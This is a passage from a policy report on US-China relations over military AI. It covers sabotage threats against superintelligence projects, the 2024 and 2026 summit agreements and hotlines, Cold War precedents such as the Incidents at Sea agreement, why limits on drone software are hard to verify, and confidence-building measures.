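| What sets off the threat | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
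| What the offender loses | Its cities | Data centres, money and some time |
| How certain the damage is | Nearly certain, if enough weapons survive | Unknown, even to the attacker |
| Can a government prove it has the means? | Yes, with tests and visible forces | Hardly, because revealing a way in lets the rival close it |
| What waiting costs | Little, if retaliatory forces are secure | Perhaps the last chance to act |

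The most important difference between threatening sabotage and nuclear deterrence is timing. A government with secure nuclear forces can wait for proof that an attack has happened, but one that relies on sabotage has to act on a forecast. That makes sabotage more like a preventive attack on a nuclear programme than like retaliation.

States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. States have been more cautious with larger powers. In 1963 American officials asked the Soviet Union about joint action to stop China from getting its first atomic bomb, but the Soviets were not interested. The United States also studied attacking the sites alone but decided against it, and China tested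 the bomb in October 1964. The United States would risk much more by bombing a Chinese data centre today.

A cyberattack would be less dangerous and easier to deny, so it is the most likely form of sabotage. Chinese hackers have already broken into American infrastructure, and American hackers have presumably done the same in China. But the victim might respond with a cyberattack of its own. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues in which each power would instead protect its essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate for attacks on it. If both governments made that threat believable, neither could easily threaten sabotage as well.

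The threat of sabotage would also fall mainly on the United States as long as American companies lead. China would have the stronger reason to sabotage, and tighter export controls would strengthen it by making it harder to catch up legally. An American official who supports both policies has to hope Beijing will accept being behind as long as nobody gets too far ahead.

Neither government has publicly said that it would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for winning the race, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believed that each country would sabotage the other's bid would have reason to reassure Beijing that the United States was not trying to win outright. China publicly calls for international cooperation on AI and has not named any project it would attack.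 Either government may have secret plans, but those can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

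## What have the two governments agreed, and could it be checked?

The United States and China have both said publicly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. A broader promise to keep people involved in military decisions is known only from an American official's television interview. None of these promises came with a way to check them, and limits on military software would be very hard to check even if both governments wanted them. Rules about things a rival can see, such as how close a drone boat may come to a ship, would be easier to check.

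### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides held no second round while Biden was in office.

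Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons in nearly the same words. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters there that open lines of communication were vital to managing the relationship (The White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

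Neither government gave up much in the Lima statement, because there is no public evidence that either had planned to let a computer start a nuclear war. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not, so the statement was a bigger step for Beijing than for Washington. A future leader who automated the decision to launch would be breaking a public promise, but outsiders probably could not tell.

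### The 2026 summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Fudan University (2026) judged that the May meeting in Beijing had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and Chinese specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

The next exchange on AI was in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The lists mostly agree on AI, but the accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ much more.

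| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet in November |
| Channel agreed in September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | No "major military operation" without a human involved (spoken) | AI should always remain "under human control" (written, with no mention of the military) |

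The Chinese wording for September comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording comes from a fact sheet in which the White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese list does not use it.

The name could cause confusion, because specialists reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. By that definition, a collision between two drone boats caused by faulty software would not be an "SI incident". The White House evidently means AI in general, but officials who pick up the phone need to know what they may report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the kinds of incident and the notices each side would give were both unclear.

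ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement also included a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This promise may matter more than the AI dialogue, because military commanders rather than trade officials would have to deal with a collision at sea.

Xinhua's list also calls for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". American strategists use "strategic stability" mainly to discuss first strikes and arms build-ups, but in the Chinese list it describes the whole relationship, including tariffs. The phrase is therefore probably not an offer to discuss nuclear forces.

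### What was only spoken

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's risks and for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

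The military promise came a day later from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how the promise would work.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent describing the promise in two ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no major operation should begin without a human. Suppose an admiral orders 200 drones to attack a fleet, and each drone chooses its own ship. A rule about launching major operations would allow this because the admiral launched the attack, but a rule about every military decision might forbid it, along with the automatic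 missile defences navies have used for decades.

If the promise covers only the start of major operations, neither country would have to change any weapon it is known to have. The Pentagon's directive already requires more than that. Beijing has not publicly confirmed even this version, so an American official who accused China of breaking the promise would have no text to cite.

The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

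### Why Beijing dislikes transparency

China set out its position on military AI in a paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021. It called on countries not to seek absolute military advantage, to keep weapons under human control, and to make sure that people could halt them at any time. It also opposed using superior AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, wording that Beijing could apply to American support for Taiwan.

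The paper asks for restraint but contains no definitions, numerical limits or inspections. This suits a country that considers itself the weaker side. China long kept its nuclear arsenal secret for a similar reason. An enemy that doesn't know how many missiles it must destroy can't be confident of destroying them all. If both countries disclosed how their drones recognize ships, the side with more missiles and better hackers could do more with the information. Most Chinese experts who wrote about military AI in the early 2020s thought that side was the United States.

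American officials find this argument less convincing than they once did. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its AI models are only a few months behind American ones. Secrecy also has a drawback for Beijing, because American planners who can't see what the PLA has will assume it has a lot.

### Why Washington doubts the hotline

American officials' main complaint is that China stops answering when a crisis starts. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing struggled for many hours to reach anyone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that nobody answered the existing hotlines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

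Beijing also suspends talks to show displeasure. It froze top-level military contacts in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. According to Pacific Forum (2024), practically no channel below the most senior officials was active in spring 2023, but there were more than 20 sets of talks by late 2024. In July 2024 China halted its talks with Washington on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

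A better phone line would not make Chinese officers quicker to answer American calls, because an officer who takes one without instructions risks his career, and the party leadership needs time to decide what he should say. The two sides agreed in August 2024 that their regional commanders would speak directly, according to BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan*. General Zhang Youxia, the senior Chinese officer in those talks, has been under investigation since January 2026, which will probably make his successors more guarded with Americans.

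In *Don't Blink*, Hawkins observes that Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, while Xi wants envoys to settle matters beforehand. Hawkins also thinks progress in one channel can help the others, which is a reason to welcome AI talks even when they achieve little on AI.

### The unofficial talks

Former officials, retired officers and scholars have been able to go into more detail than diplomats. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired US general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. The participants discussed, among other things, which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI.

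They had trouble agreeing on terms, and part of their effort went into a glossary. The difficulty is partly that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warned of AI's "safety risks", but Xinhua's Korean account (2026) uses a word that normally means security. A Chinese delegation that has agreed to discuss *anquan* might prepare to talk about American hacking, while the Americans prepare to talk about faulty software.

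Participants in such a dialogue can't commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials would be afraid to raise. They may have helped prepare the Lima statement, though there is little public evidence of this.

### Confidence-building and arms control

The two governments' agreements on AI are all at most confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce misunderstanding. Arms control goes further by limiting which weapons a country may have or how it may use them, usually in a binding treaty.

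An AI hotline and an arms control treaty differ most in what happens if one side cheats. If China ignores a hotline, the United States is hardly worse off than it was without one, but the United States could lose a war if it scraps 10,000 drones under a treaty that China secretly breaks. Governments therefore demand much more checking before they accept arms control.

Critics reply that promises that are easy to make can do harm by making leaders feel safer than they are. This is a reasonable objection to Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement, which might lead Americans to believe that China has accepted a limit it has never mentioned. It applies less to a hotline that both sides test regularly, because the tests show them whether it works.

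### What worked in the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link. The link was a teleprinter, not a telephone, so leaders could write in their own language and take time over their replies. Operators tested it every hour. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

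American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other through the 1960s, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres and to keep a safe distance. By a common estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a few years later.

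The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement was formal, but it did not limit how many ships or weapons either side could have. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see when another ship aimed its guns at him. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view. Both navies wanted the agreement to work because neither wanted to lose a ship by accident, and the Soviets liked being treated as the Americans' equals.

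The United States and China have already copied much of this. They have held maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement, set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 agreement as a model for AI. They think such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

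The US–China record on military safety is worse than the US–Soviet one. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. American and Soviet forces met in many seas, and each side wanted its own patrols to be safe, whereas American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, where Beijing would like the Americans to leave. Chinese officials have compared safety rules for these encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If they believe that such rules would encourage American patrols, some danger is useful to them, and no version of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea will fully work.

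AI could also make the hotline less useful. Johnson could explain what his aircraft were doing because he had given the order. If a drone boat rams a Chinese ship because of a software fault, the president might need days to learn why, and couldn't explain it over the hotline until then.

### Why limits on software are hard to check

Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, inspectors watched crews cut up or blow up the missiles. Americans stationed outside a Soviet factory could X-ray large containers leaving it. Missiles are hard to hide, and a country that had destroyed its own would need a long time to replace them.

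Suppose instead that a treaty banned drones that attack ships without a person's approval. An inspector visits a Chinese base with 1,000 drones and finds that each one asks for approval before it attacks. After she leaves, technicians install an update that removes the request. The update takes perhaps an afternoon and doesn't change how the drones look.

More inspections help only if the banned software is on the drones when inspectors examine them. If 50 of the 1,000 drones carried it and inspectors examined 20 at random, they would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the owner kept the software on a memory stick until war began, they would find none however many drones they examined.

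Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A program can reduce any software to a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if even one character of the software changes. China could give the United States the hash of its approved drone software, and inspectors could later check that a drone's software still produced the same hash, without reading the code. But the inspectors would have to trust the chip that calculates the hash. They would also learn nothing about drones they had not been shown or about what the approved software does.

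To find out when the other side's software would attack, each government would need to test it or examine it directly, which would give away secrets. An American engineer with a copy of a Chinese target-recognition model could search for paint patterns that make it mistake a destroyer for a ferry. Even with a full copy, the engineer could not be sure of finding every situation in which the model would attack, since developers can't do that reliably either.

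In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that an agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating but not so much that it exposes a country to attack, and that for many weapons no level of inspection does both. Military and civilian versions of AI look alike, and the technology is spread through both the economy and the armed forces. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that control is hardest when a technology has both of these features.

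A limit on the largest training runs might be possible to monitor, because they need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings that satellites can see. Such a limit would do little about drones, whose models are much smaller.

### Measures that need little checking

The most promising measures are those that a rival can observe from outside or that a government has its own reasons to keep.

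**Marking.** Drone boats and aircraft could carry a particular light or radio signal to show that they have no crew. A captain who saw it would know that no lives were at risk aboard and that the craft might respond automatically. The captain could often see that nobody was on board but could not see how much the craft decides for itself, so a mark claiming to show its degree of autonomy would be much less useful. Marking might also invite theft; a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in 2016. In a war, both sides would switch the signals off.

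In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous craft modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It might prevent a clash like the hypothetical one at Scarborough Shoal, where two drone boats followed conflicting rules about distance. If both navies programmed their boats to keep 500 metres apart and slow down when another vessel came closer, the chase would not start. Either side could measure the distance by radar.

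Such rules would have to settle the legal status of drone boats. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, so lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed boat has a warship's protection from seizure. China would also hesitate to sign anything that seemed to accept American patrols near the shoal, though the rules could state that they do not affect either side's claims.

In September 2024 China told the United States and some other governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning. The two countries could give each other similar warning before large tests of armed drones. Satellites would often reveal an unannounced test. They would not reveal software tests inside a laboratory, but those are much less likely to look like the start of an attack.

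Neither side can check the Lima promise to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither has much reason to break it, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war would destroy the country whose computer made the mistake. The two governments could extend the promise to the warnings leaders receive, for instance by agreeing that no single AI model should interpret both satellite and radar data. Their officers could explain how they guard against false alarms without revealing where the sensors are.

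Armed forces could build circuit breakers into their drones, pausing them much as a trading halt stopped the flash crash of 2010. For example, after any use of force, every drone boat within 20 kilometres might withdraw and wait ten minutes for an officer's orders. A navy would benefit from adopting this even if its rival did not, because its own software could no longer turn one mistake into a battle.

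An enemy could trigger the pause deliberately. If the first Chinese shot sent Taiwan's drones home, they would be useless against an invasion fleet. Circuit breakers therefore suit peacetime patrols, and commanders would have to be able to turn them off. This means they can't serve as a promise about how a country will fight, but they are meant to deal with peacetime accidents. A shared stop signal that both sides' drones obeyed would be more ambitious and probably less wise, since whoever learned to fake it could disarm the other side.

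### The wider forums

Both countries also take part in international talks on military AI, but they have rarely supported the same text since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain") summits. The United Nations has debated autonomous weapons for longer.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, REAIM summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
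| November 2023 | American-led declaration on responsible military AI | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint, REAIM summit in Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration, REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |

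None of these texts is binding. China has fairly consistently spoken in favour of human control but avoided most documents that Western governments have drafted. Biden's officials wrote or supported such texts to set norms without a treaty, while Trump's reject most international rules on AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration, and its effect is limited without the two leading military AI powers.

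The most formal talks take place in Geneva under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts has met there since 2017 and was due to finish its work for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block any result.

China and the United States disagree about which autonomous weapons a ban would cover. China has proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, meaning weapons that nobody could stop after launch, that would kill indiscriminately and that would learn in unexpected ways. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as any that select and attack targets by themselves once activated. That includes many of the drones both countries are now building, and Washington opposes a treaty to ban them.
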